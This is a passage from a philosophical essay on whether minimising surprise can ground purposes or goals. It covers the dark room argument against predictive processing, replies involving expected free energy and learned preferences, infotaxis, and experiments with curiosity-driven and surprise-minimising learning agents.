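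The cup of tea fails this stricter test. "It wants to be at room temperature" predicts where it will end up, but Newton's law of cooling is just as short and also gives its temperature at every moment before then. The thermostat is borderline for the reason Orseau and colleagues gave. A list of the dog's reactions would have to grow with every new obstacle, while its goal and a few beliefs would still predict roughly what it does. The interpretive view also handles cases that are difficult for rival views. It gives Swampman purposes from his first moment, because wanting a drink predicts his movements as well as it predicts Davidson's. For the swimmer who drowns trying to save a stranger, her purpose is whatever best explains why she swims towards the stranger and away from the shore.

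The view explains less well how an end can belong to the system itself. The intentional stance applies to a self-driving car as easily as to a dog, even though a passenger chose the car's destination. Dennett thought this difference between the car and the dog was much shallower than it looks. He described a vending machine, built to accept American quarters, that someone moves to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in America, but it is no longer one in Panama once the owners have chosen the machine because it accepts the coin, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argued that natural selection gives people their purposes in the same way that the owners give the machine its purpose, and that nobody's purposes are of a more original kind than the machine's.

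That argument depends on the selection history that teleosemantics uses, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict on Swampman. If Swampman's purposes need only a pattern in his behaviour, so do the machine's, and it has the same purposes in both countries because it behaves the same way in both. If instead the machine's success depends on why its owners keep it, two systems that behave identically can have different purposes, and an interpreter whose stance is based on behaviour alone can't tell them apart.

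## Must a goal be built in before surprise can be minimised?

People usually explain why a dog ran to the wood by saying that it believes the hare is there and wants to catch it. Predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference, treats both the belief and the desire as predictions. In its most ambitious versions, the brain does nothing except reduce the errors in its predictions, and wanting the hare is one way of predicting it. Critics test this claim by imagining an agent in a dark room who can predict everything that happens there and so seems to have no reason to leave.

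### The dark room argument

In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. An animal's actions serve only to minimise surprise.
2. Nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room in which nothing changes.
3. An animal that could reach such a room would therefore go in and stay there.
4. Animals do not live like this, and any that did would starve without reproducing.
5. Something other than minimising surprise must therefore move them.

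A defender of the theory has to reject one of the first two premises. *The Problems with Prediction* points out that rejecting the first would mean giving up the theory's main attraction, which is that it explains perception and action by a single process. Most defenders therefore reject the second.

Saying that the animal would get hungry and go out for food does not answer the argument, because hunger in an empty room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut and predicting his own hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Everyone agrees that a hungry person would leave, but the question is why reducing prediction error would make her do so.

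### Surprise depends on what the animal expects

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) set out the standard reply as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston says the second premise rests on confusing how much a room varies with how surprising it is to the animal inside.

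In an invented example, a dark room always looks the same, while a meadow presents four sights equally often. One animal has a model suited to meadows, which gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally among the four sights. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 among the sights.

| | Dark room | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of what the animal sees (nats) | 0 | 1.39 |
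| Average surprisal for the meadow animal | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| Average surprisal for the cave animal | 0.05 | 4.38 |

The dark room has lower entropy than the meadow, but the meadow animal finds it about twice as surprising. Friston adds that some species have evolved to live in caves. For this reason, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats the dark room as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise" rather than a real problem.

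The reply defeats the second premise as stated, but whether a goal must be built in now depends on where the animal's expectations come from. Thornton presents a dilemma. If an animal's probabilities are just the frequencies of its raw sensations, it should seek the least stimulating place it can find. If theorists may give the animal any model they like, they can make any behaviour minimise surprise, and the claim that animals minimise surprise becomes true by definition.

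He illustrates the second possibility with four camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimise surprise and detect a pink blob in their images, but each calculates probabilities differently. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second treats blobs as normal and does nothing. The third avoids areas without texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

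Friston answers that only one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that someone must first decide what job the robots have and over what period to judge them. A wood contains many kinds of animal, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be the best. Friston replies that the job is to keep free energy low over time. But the robot that does nothing already does that, and its designer would still scrap it because the designer's goal is to have the match filmed.

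### Predictions that evidence does not change

Defenders can make the meadow animal's expectations less arbitrary by including its sense of its own body. A mammal that expects to be fed and watered will find the room more surprising as it grows hungry and thirsty. This works only if the animal keeps that expectation despite the evidence against it.

Suppose an animal begins with the equivalent of ten hours' experience, in one of which it was hungry. It gives hunger a probability of 0.1, which is a surprisal of 2.30 nats. If it then spends 80 hungry hours in the room and updates its model by counting, it has been hungry in 81 hours out of 90, so it has come to expect hunger, and the surprisal falls to 0.11. Had it begun with the equivalent of 1,000 hours' experience and the same proportion of hunger, it would have been hungry in 180 hours out of 1,080, and the surprisal would still be 1.79.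 In these theories, this kind of confidence is called precision. Contrary evidence changes a precise prediction less, so the animal is more likely to remove the error by acting.

Sun and Firestone argue that a thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking can remove the error either by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and the second is often easier. A defender of surprise minimisation could treat the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" as impossible to revise. But people do go without water when it is unsafe, during a religious fast or on hunger strike, and they seem to do so by revising exactly this prediction. If the defender adds an exception for each case, they must explain where the exceptions come from, since nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast.

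Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, raises a similar dilemma. He argues that attempts to solve the dark room problem within predictive theories are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. A fixed prediction about drinking gives the wrong result for someone who is fasting. A prediction that covers every circumstance soon becomes unmanageable, because 10 yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million.

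A defender could object that a good model can avoid listing the combinations by giving each consideration a weight, adding up the weights and predicting drinking when the total is high enough. That would be tractable, but the total would then do what a value does in ordinary theories of choice.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe a related argument that Klein made in 2020. Predictions must resist revision to cause action, yet they must be open to revision for an animal to learn that something is no longer worth having. A thirsty animal should not take a long drought as evidence that it does not drink, but it should change its behaviour at once on learning that the water is contaminated. Someone whose desires are separate from her beliefs can keep her beliefs about thirst and stop wanting that water.

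In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) also doubts that the brain has the resources to handle motivation through error signals alone. He imagines someone who opens her front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal is a single bit meaning "wrong", her brain has to keep guessing. With 1,000 equally likely possibilities, it would need about 500 guesses on average, a delay that would be dangerous if the animal were a lion. A signal detailed enough to identify the elephant could do so without any prediction. This does not rule out predictive theories, since signals of intermediate detail are possible and Klein accepts that some local predictive models succeed. But it means that a formula that matches an animal's behaviour may not describe how its brain produces that behaviour.

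Klein thinks the free energy principle can be saved only if it is treated as a highly idealised model, and so as literally false, like a frictionless plane in physics. He thinks real organisms might then have many kinds of motivational states that are consistent with the principle. But this defence gives up the claim that prediction is all there is.

### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the predictions that drive action are "optimistic". An animal's model may keep predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so the animal keeps looking for food. They cite placebo treatments, in which confidently expecting relief helps to bring it about, with effects on responses as far down as the spinal cord. The effect varies with the patient's confidence.

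On their account, no prediction is permanently a goal or permanently a belief. A child may see herself as brilliant at maths and work to make it true. If she does badly, she may lower her opinion of herself, so a prediction that had guided her actions is now revised to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, predictions that come from an ideology have temporarily become more precise than those about the body. This answers the objection that action requires predictions nobody can revise, but it doesn't explain why precision shifts at the right moment. If the hunger striker raises the precision of her political predictions because she wants the strike to succeed, the explanation relies on a desire. Junker and colleagues add that a brain mechanism that chose when to adjust precision would be a small agent inside the agent, and its motives would also need explaining.

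Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, suggest that feelings adjust the precision, or reliability, that the brain assigns to its predictions about the results of acting. These adjustments make a person's surroundings seem full of inviting possibilities. To a thirsty walker, for example, a drinking fountain stands out from the rest of the street. They call the predictions with the highest priority "first priors", and argue that people use them to make sense of situations through feeling. On this account, nobody has to set precision at will. They also try to explain desire, which is a more modest aim than doing without it. But a first prior has to get its priority from somewhere, and a feeling of thirst already favours water.

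In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) reply that we have to know what someone wants before we can say which of her predictions are optimistic, because being optimistic is roughly predicting that what one wants will happen. For most people, a feast with friends is an optimistic prediction, while an ascetic's might be a day of solitary meditation. Defining optimism by what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce does not fit the ascetic.

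Sun and Firestone also change the room to a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. No bodily prediction fails there, but most people would still want to leave. A defender of surprise minimisation can add that people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone fear that such additions will never end. They compare these additions to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that this claim was either false or so elastic that it could explain anything. Similarly, "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" sounds like an explanation, but the same kind of explanation could be given for any behaviour.

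Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that ordinary explanations, such as "we give to charity because we want to act charitably", are just as circular. That sentence is circular on its own, but a desire can combine with other beliefs to yield new predictions. For example, someone who wants to help the poor and believes that a charity wastes its money should give to a different one.

Some who share the defenders' general approach also reject the talk of optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent that sought out dark rooms would also expect its own characteristic states, although nobody would call that optimistic. Defenders could drop the word and speak only of predictions that drive action, but they would then have to say which predictions those are, and pessimistic predictions make this difficult.

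Suppose a man going out for the evening predicts, from long experience, that he will drink too much, so he asks his friends to watch him and takes less cash. In ordinary terms, he believes he will drink too much but doesn't want to. If confident predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, his prediction should make him drink more. Sun and Firestone also mention people who expect a stock-market crash without trying to cause one.

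Van de Cruys and colleagues partially answer the second case by holding that predictions of the body's own movements are especially able to trigger action. A crash is not a movement of the investor's body, but drinking does consist of such movements. The defender could say that the man has a more precise prediction of staying sober, but he sincerely denies expecting that. The theory then needs predictions to play two roles, representing what the man thinks will happen and what he is trying to bring about.

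### Believing blue and wanting red

Junker and colleagues argue that active inference already contains this division. The "optimistic" version of predictive processing has only predictions of varying precision, whereas models that use expected free energy have a separate preference distribution. A standard model of the second type stores three sets of numbers, which are the probability of each observation in each hidden state, the probability that an action will lead from one state to the next, and the preferences.

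Suppose an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue around it. It learns to expect blue everywhere, yet still prefers red. Junker and colleagues call this agent Humean, after the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs and desires are distinct and that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Proponents of the theory often write that a preference is just a prior belief. Junker and colleagues reply that in this branch of mathematics, "belief" can mean any probability distribution. The rest of the model determines whether the agent updates that distribution to fit the world or uses it as a guide for changing the world.

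Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer had defended a similar view in 2022, using simulations of agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. According to Junker and colleagues, the three argue that some terms in expected free energy function as desires do in everyday psychology, so an organism that minimises free energy can still want things.

An invented calculation shows how reasons can differ when beliefs are the same. Three agents sit in a dark room that certainly contains no food. Each assigns a probability of 0.5 to food being outside and would find out by leaving. They differ only in how strongly they prefer to find food.

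| Preference for food | Expected free energy of staying | Expected free energy of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.51 | Leaves |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | Leaves |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stays |

The first agent would leave even if the formula ignored information, because its expected surprisal is 2.30 nats inside and 1.20 outside. For the second, expected surprisal is 0.69 in both places, so only the information gain makes it go. The third stays in the room, and nothing has gone wrong with its reasoning. (Whether information gain alone can give an agent a direction is a separate question.)

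The mathematics also shows how closely such preferences correspond to desires. Suppose that an agent assigns a value u(o) to every outcome, as in ordinary decision theory. A modeller can turn these values into a preference distribution:

c(o) = exp(u(o)) / Σ exp(u(o′))

The sum covers all possible outcomes and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

−ln c(o) = −u(o) + a constant

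The agent that minimises expected surprisal under c therefore makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises expected value. In the table, a preference of 0.9 for food amounts to valuing food 2.20 units more than no food. Modellers use this equivalence. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes artificial agents whose preferences come straight from the reward functions of reinforcement learning. At this level, "prediction" is another name for desire. The new name has the practical advantage of putting value in the same units as information, so a planner can add them, but it does not explain why the agent values food.

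### When nobody supplies the preference

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent whose preference distribution is not built in. It comes from the agent's own model of the world, so the agent prefers whatever the model already makes probable, regardless of the action it takes. Under the usual rule, this agent would head for the dark room. The designers avoid this with a scaling parameter that makes the agent favour actions expected to improve its model, so they still have to decide in advance that it should learn.

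Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, reach a compatible conclusion from an agent-based simulation. They attribute the paradox mainly to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model only has to be accurate, an agent that correctly predicts it will starve does as well as one that correctly predicts it will eat.

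An agent can also learn its preferences. In simulations that Noor Sajid and colleagues published in 2021, an agent first explored and then came to prefer the outcomes it had observed most often. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a diner who orders at random from an Italian menu, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must be her favourite. In one simulated environment, the agent met obstacles more often than the goal state and learned to seek out the obstacles.

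The result shows that an agent can acquire something like a goal without anyone specifying its content. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, accepts that learned preferences may conflict with the rewards in the environment, and counts an agent as successful if it learns and maintains consistent behaviour. But this is a poor standard for purpose, because while the agent is still learning, it comes to prefer anything that keeps thwarting it. People sometimes grow fond of what they are used to, but they can also dislike a dish after one bite or still hate a job after 30 years.

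### The spider that has to leave

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, uses the male funnel-web spider as a Darwinian version of the dark room. The spider can live for many years in his den, ambushing passing prey, so hunger will not drive him out. He has to leave to mate, because no female will come to him, and life outside is far less predictable. Staying for one more day always avoids surprises, but males that always stayed would leave no offspring.

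The neuroscientist Anil Seth answers dark room arguments by saying that living things must let some things change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spider's body is perfectly stable in the den, and that reproduction is not a way of keeping something the same. He accepts that selection sometimes favours strategies with steady results, but a high enough reward can outweigh the risk. For example, if cautious males of some species left two offspring each, while nine in ten bold males left none and the tenth left 50, the bold males would average five.

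In a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, Lundh (2026) thinks that an earlier version of Godfrey-Smith's argument misses its target, because surprise always depends on the model of a particular species or individual. On this view, a mature male spider might expect to meet a female, and would then find an empty den surprising. The reply is consistent, but it works by putting mating into the spider's expectations. Lundh resists calling such preferred states beliefs. He doubts that bacteria have beliefs about how likely events are, and insists that prescriptions do not reduce to descriptions.

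Godfrey-Smith's other example is harder for the defender. Some corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea when they detect certain environmental cues. If other corals nearby do the same, fertilisation can follow, but the corals never sense whether it does. Suppose one coral releases on the right night and another, whose model predicts a later date, releases a night too late. Each has acted as its own model predicts and gets no sign of failure afterwards, so surprisal is low for both, though only the first has done well. Godfrey-Smith thinks that if we say the population registers the error when genes for good timing spread, "prediction" becomes only a metaphor and no longer constrains what any individual does.

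### Where each account finds the preferences

Friston's appeal to evolution makes the answer depend on the teleosemantic view, on which the spider's readiness to leave his den is for mating because selection preserved it for that. Van de Cruys and colleagues lean more towards self-maintenance. They say that once a theorist has specified an organism and given it initial expectations that suit its "viability conditions", everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This fits the dynamical view, which derives an animal's basic ends from what keeps it alive. The spider's case counts against relying on viability alone, since he can survive in his den.

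A cyberneticist would treat the preference distribution as one of Powers's reference signals, which doesn't explain where an animal's highest references come from. An interpretivist need not look for a source inside the animal or in its past, because on this view its preferences are whichever ones best predict what it does. But observers cannot always infer beliefs and goals separately, so they may have some choice about whether to say that the spider expects a female or wants one. None of the four accounts derives its answer from the equation for surprisal.

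### Findings that would favour either side

Sun and Firestone complain that defenders call the theory testable without saying what should raise or lower anyone's confidence in it. Some possible findings would bear on whether desires are a separate kind of state.

An experimenter could teach a rat that a tone nearly always precedes sugar water, then make the rat ill once after it drinks sugar water with no tone present. Psychologists call this devaluation. If the rat still expected sugar water on hearing the tone but no longer approached it, its motivation would have changed without its expectation changing. This would count against a theory with only one kind of state. An active inference model with a separate preference distribution could accommodate the result, but it would need a rule for changing preferences after one bad experience, without waiting for the frequencies to change.

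A defender could explain the rat's behaviour by saying that the precision of some prediction had fallen. That explanation could fit any result unless researchers measured precision independently of how hard the rat works for the drink. The replacement theory would gain strong support if one such measure forecast both how readily animals revise their expectations and how hard they act to fulfil them, across hunger, thirst and sex, without a separate signal for value. The placebo results support the theory slightly, because confidence changes the outcome, but patients also want relief, so those results do not separate predicting from wanting. A better test would raise people's confidence that they are about to do something they don't want to do, such as drink too much, and see whether they then do it more.

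Simulations could test the claim that everything follows from viability conditions. The modellers would publish an agent's initial expectations and learning rule beforehand and add nothing later. If the agent began to fast, or to risk its life for another, through learning alone, defenders of the claim could fairly say that they had explained those desires instead of relabelling them. The agent that learned to seek obstacles is a discouraging precedent. Even if a simulation succeeded, the initial expectations would still be built in, and an agent that started out expecting darkness would have learned something else.

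## Does choosing which surprises to seek give a system a direction?

An agent's starting expectations determine what will surprise it, but they may leave open which surprises it will accept. One proposal is that a system starts to have purposes when it accepts some surprises now to learn from them, as a dog does when it leaves the last patch of scent to look for the trail. This exchange gives the system a direction that it would lack if it only reacted to its surroundings to keep surprise low.

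### Curiosity in the service of a predictable future

Sun and Firestone objected that some things that draw people out of dark rooms, such as rollercoasters and poetry, seem to bring no practical benefit even in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that actions change what an agent will sense later. An agent that has to minimise prediction error over a long period must therefore find out how the world works, which makes it "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

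A simple maze shows when this is right. Suppose food is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm, and a sign near the entrance shows which. The agent's preference distribution gives finding food a probability of 0.9. If the agent picks an arm without looking, the expected surprisal of how the trip ends is 1.20 nats. If it reads the sign and follows it, the expected surprisal is 0.11 nats. Even an agent that ranks plans only by the expected surprisal of the ending will therefore prefer to read the sign, as long as it can plan to turn left or right according to what it reads.

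Now add another sign that gives the maze's construction date. Reading it might remove just as much uncertainty, but the date doesn't help the agent find the food, so the agent has no reason to look. Long-run minimisation therefore supports curiosity about whatever will help the agent get what it already prefers. The agent would be curious about the date only if it also valued information for its own sake, which doesn't follow from wanting a predictable future.

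Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They don't regard this as a failure, because they treat the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, for example about eye movements, rather than a hypothesis itself.

Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, takes the gap more seriously. He calls it the "Merely Modest Exploration Trap", because an agent that explores only to reduce later errors would still lack the human taste for novelty and play. He answers that people reduce prediction error in surroundings they keep changing. A pianist learns to predict complex melodies, but other people keep writing new ones. Clark also gives a role to inherited brain structures that add weight to biologically valuable signals, and he suggests that a population with both bold and cautious explorers is more robust.

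This explains why people in a concert hall never run out of things to predict, but it explains less well why they go in. Clark answers that cultural practices make use of "ancient reward systems", so at this point in his account, value explains why people go in.

### Does information gain follow from minimising surprise?

Seth and colleagues also claim that the terms in expected free energy that favour exploration arise naturally from the mathematics, "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". Three of the letter's four authors had reached a very different conclusion in a paper that the letter cites. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, ask what happens if one takes ordinary variational free energy and works out what it will be after an action. They call the result the free energy of the future:

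FEF(π) = −E[ln p(o | s)] + information gain

The first term is the inaccuracy of the system's model, averaged over the outcomes it predicts. The second is expected complexity, which equals information gain. In this formula, learning counts as a penalty.

This makes a large difference to the dog hunting the hare. If the dog's model contains only its predictions and no preferences, the free energy of the future equals the entropy of what the dog will smell. At the edge of the wood, inaccuracy is zero and information gain is 0.693 nats, for a total of 0.693. At the old resting place, inaccuracy is 0.500 nats and information gain is zero, for a total of 0.500. The dog would therefore choose the resting place over the wood, and it would choose a dark, odourless room over both, because the total there is zero. Extending ordinary free energy into the future thus fails to solve the dark room problem.

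Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting information gain from the free energy of the future yields expected free energy. They conclude that the information-gain term is there "by construction" and does not come from minimising free energy. They also note that the free energy of the future is never smaller than expected surprisal, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on expected surprisal. Expected free energy is usually below expected surprisal, as it was for the dog's trip to the wood, and the gap would be wider if the dog expected to learn more.

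Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the futures a system predicts diverge from the futures it prefers. It contains the same information-gain term and, unlike expected free energy, becomes ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived. They expect it to produce the same exploratory behaviour, but it does not always lead to the same choice. When the dog's estimates are exact, the new score equals the risk term alone, which is 0.511 for the wood and 0.044 for the resting place, so the dog goes to the resting place. The rest of the formula favours places where observations are hard to predict, and here that preference outweighs the information gain. The replacement also needs a preferred future from the start.

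Some replies derive expected free energy from physics. Da Costa and colleagues assume that a system persists and keeps returning to a steady-state distribution, which they identify with its preferences. They argue that the system's most likely courses of action then minimise expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues answer in a footnote that this argument recasts the problem in terms of a different quantity, the Gibbs free energy, which needs its own justification. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) gives a later derivation, in which the most likely paths of certain systems "look as if they are maximising expected information gain" while keeping expected cost low. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" for selecting such paths.

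If these derivations are sound, the term is not arbitrary. But they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions, and they establish what the paths of those systems look like. A theorist who claims that a dog leaves a room in order to learn something still has to show that learning helps produce the movement. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) instead describes expected free energy as information gain with costs or constraints added, which makes curiosity the starting point rather than something to be derived from a dislike of surprise.

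Another reply keeps variational free energy and changes the agent's model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, prove that an agent can plan by expected free energy, plus a cost for changing its beliefs, while minimising only variational free energy. To do this, they add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These priors give high probability to plans that could lead to many different states, to states in which observations are predictable, and to observations that would teach the agent about unknown features of its surroundings.

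One test of the idea used a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue, placed off the direct route, that showed which arm held it. Over 200 episodes, an agent with the epistemic priors visited the cue and reached the reward every time. Two versions without the priors had the same preference for the reward but never visited the cue, and they chose the correct arm in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes. In another task, where an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the priors made no difference because the key and door came into view as the agent moved around. The agent with the priors and the better of the two versions without them each succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes.

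Nuijten and colleagues present this as bringing planning under the same principle as perception. The mathematics supports that, but the maze results also support Millidge and colleagues, because agents that minimised free energy without the extra priors showed no curiosity. The extra priors are also not priors in the ordinary sense, since the formulas calculate them from the agent's current estimates. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the method to more kinds of unknown, describes the approach as "keep the objective and change the model". The modeller still adds the preference for information, but now adds it to the model instead of the objective.

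Nuijten and colleagues also call the priors necessary for reliable information-seeking. That holds for the planners they compared, but a planner that could predict that it would act on the cue would visit it for the reward alone, as the agent in the maze with the sign does.

### Direction without a destination

To choose one surprise over another, a system needs a way to rank them. A bacterium that tumbles at random also exposes itself to new conditions, but the tumble doesn't favour any of them. A system could instead rank possible surprises by how much it would learn from each.

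Infotaxis is a search method that works this way. The physicists Massimo Vergassola, Emmanuel Villermaux and Boris Shraiman published it in 2007 as a way to find the source of a smell in turbulent air, where the scent arrives in scattered puffs with no smooth trail to follow. The searcher keeps a map of the probability that the source is in each place. At every step it makes the move it expects to reduce the map's entropy the most. The researchers tested the method with a computer model of a plume and with experimental data on mixing flows. The searcher zigzagged and swept from side to side, much as moths do when they follow a scent.

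Suppose the source is equally likely to be in any of eight places, so the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the searcher flies to one of them, it has a one-in-eight chance of finding the source, and otherwise seven places remain. The expected fall in entropy is 0.38 nats. If it flies instead to a spot where the presence or absence of a puff would rule out four of the places, the fall is 0.69 nats, so it goes there even though the source is certainly not at that spot.

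The searcher seems to have a clear purpose, even though it didn't need a preference for the smell. But its map has only one unknown, the location of the source, and the researchers chose that unknown. If the searcher were also uncertain about the number of trees in the wood, and treated both unknowns as equally important, it might spend its time counting trees. Its direction therefore depends on which unknown it is set to resolve, as well as on its drive to resolve it.

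Even when a searcher asks the right question, information gain is an odd substitute for wanting to reach the source. If only two possible locations remain and the searcher finds nothing at one, it knows the source is at the other. The entropy is then zero and no move can lower it, so infotaxis gives the searcher no reason to fly on. This rarely matters in turbulent air, because a searcher seldom locates a source exactly before reaching it. But a male moth following a female's scent still wants to reach her after working out where she is.

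An agent that ranked surprises by information gain alone could also score highly without making progress towards anything. It could repeatedly toss a fair coin under a cup and lift the cup to see how it landed, gaining ln 2, or 0.693 nats, each time. Finding food would rank higher only if it yielded more information.

The alternative is to rank surprises by whether they lead to outcomes the system prefers. The agent would then leave the coin and look for food, but it would do so because it already preferred food. Expected free energy combines the two rankings, and the choice between the wood and the resting place showed that a small change in preference can reverse the result. Ranking by information therefore gives the system a direction but no particular outcome to aim for, while ranking by preference directs it towards an outcome it already preferred.

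A defender could object that a system can have a purpose without having a particular goal. A naturalist who goes into a wood to see what lives there has a purpose even if she is not looking for owls or any other particular animal, and her walk succeeds if she learns something new. This seems right, so wanting to know can be a purpose. But some creatures have this purpose and others lack it, so it needs an explanation just as hunger does, and minimising surprise does not provide one.

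Exploration can also lead to new preferences, as when someone tries climbing out of curiosity and comes to love it. But people learn from trying things they turn out to dislike too, so something other than the amount learned must explain why the climber goes back.

### Agents that seek surprise and agents that avoid it

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested artificial agents that were rewarded only for surprisal. Each agent predicted features of the next image and received a larger reward when its prediction was worse. The researchers ran these agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games, and withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended.

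The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, breaking bricks makes the patterns more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent learned to break them. It also learned to stay alive, because losing returned it to an unbroken wall it had seen many times. In a few games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at arranging novelty to lead people through a task. Much of the direction in the agents' behaviour therefore came from the design of the games.

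The researchers then put a television in a three-dimensional maze and let the agent control it. An agent that can produce unpredictable pictures can "reward itself without making any actual progress". *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) attributes this fault to a mismatch between prediction error and the value of information. The error stays high while the agent watches a random screen, but the agent learns nothing useful from it.

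*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) did the reverse and rewarded agents for low surprise. Each agent kept a record of the states it had met in the current episode and received more reward when the next state was probable given that record. Such an agent might do nothing in a quiet world, but Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that become disorderly by themselves, such as Tetris, in which blocks keep falling until they fill the board. An agent without access to the score learned to clear rows and eventually played without losing, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied heaps of blocks and played worse over time. Other surprise-avoiding agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

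Another test bears on the claim that minimising surprise over the long run makes an agent curious. Enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room behind doors that changed position from one episode to the next. Looking for the doors raised surprise at first, but there was very little surprise inside the room. The best policy was therefore to search for it, and trained agents did so, but only after the researchers added a separate bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Without the bonus, the agents explored too little to discover this policy, even though the objective favoured it.

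The agents that avoided surprise also needed something to treat as familiar. When Berseth and colleagues pre-filled an agent's record with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble that pattern. In the ordinary game, the record began with whatever the agent saw first. In both cases, the agent worked to keep what it was used to, much as an agent that expects darkness from the start would seek dark places.

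Agents that seek surprise and agents that avoid it can therefore each look purposeful or foolish, depending on the environment a researcher puts them in. Later work has mostly treated surprise as one factor among several. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes an energy-use controller with a main reward concerning energy and an extra reward for low surprise, weighted at about 0.12. The extra reward made energy use steadier, but the engineers had already chosen the controller's purpose.

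### Learning progress

An older remedy for the random screen is to reward an agent for errors that shrink over time, rather than for error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 1991. The agent is rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions or performance improve. It makes no progress on pure noise or on tasks it has already mastered. A difficult but learnable task offers progress until the agent masters it and moves on.

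Researchers still use the random screen as a test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 cells. In half of them, the agent sees a new string of 200 random binary digits on every visit, while the other 450 are perfectly learnable. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the error in the agent's predictions for the learnable cells. Under a 1991 scheme that the paper calls "Curiosity V1", the average error over five runs was 7.11, close to the 7.07 that comes from predicting one half for every digit. Under Schmidhuber's "Curiosity V2", it was 2.94. The labels presumably refer to his move from rewarding error to rewarding its reduction. If so, that change allowed the agent to learn about the learnable cells.

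People seem to be sensitive to learning progress too. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four monster families, the food depended on the monster's features, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth it was random, though nobody told the participants. After trying each family 15 times, participants made 250 more guesses and could choose a family each time.

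Ten and colleagues told about half of the participants to learn as much as they could for a test, and told the others to choose whatever they liked. The test group made 37 per cent of their guesses on the random family. The others made 23 per cent of theirs on it, and gave the largest share, 33 per cent, to the easiest family. Still, 52 of the 186 people without a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected one. The researchers found that statistical models fitted people's choices best when they included both learning progress and how often a person had been right.

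People guided only by learning progress would soon have left the random monsters, so something else must also have guided those who expected a test. They may have persisted because they wanted to master everything and could not tell that one family was unlearnable. The two groups did equally well in the practice round, and only their instructions differed. Giving people a different goal changed which surprises they sought, as we would expect if the ranking of surprises depends partly on a goal.

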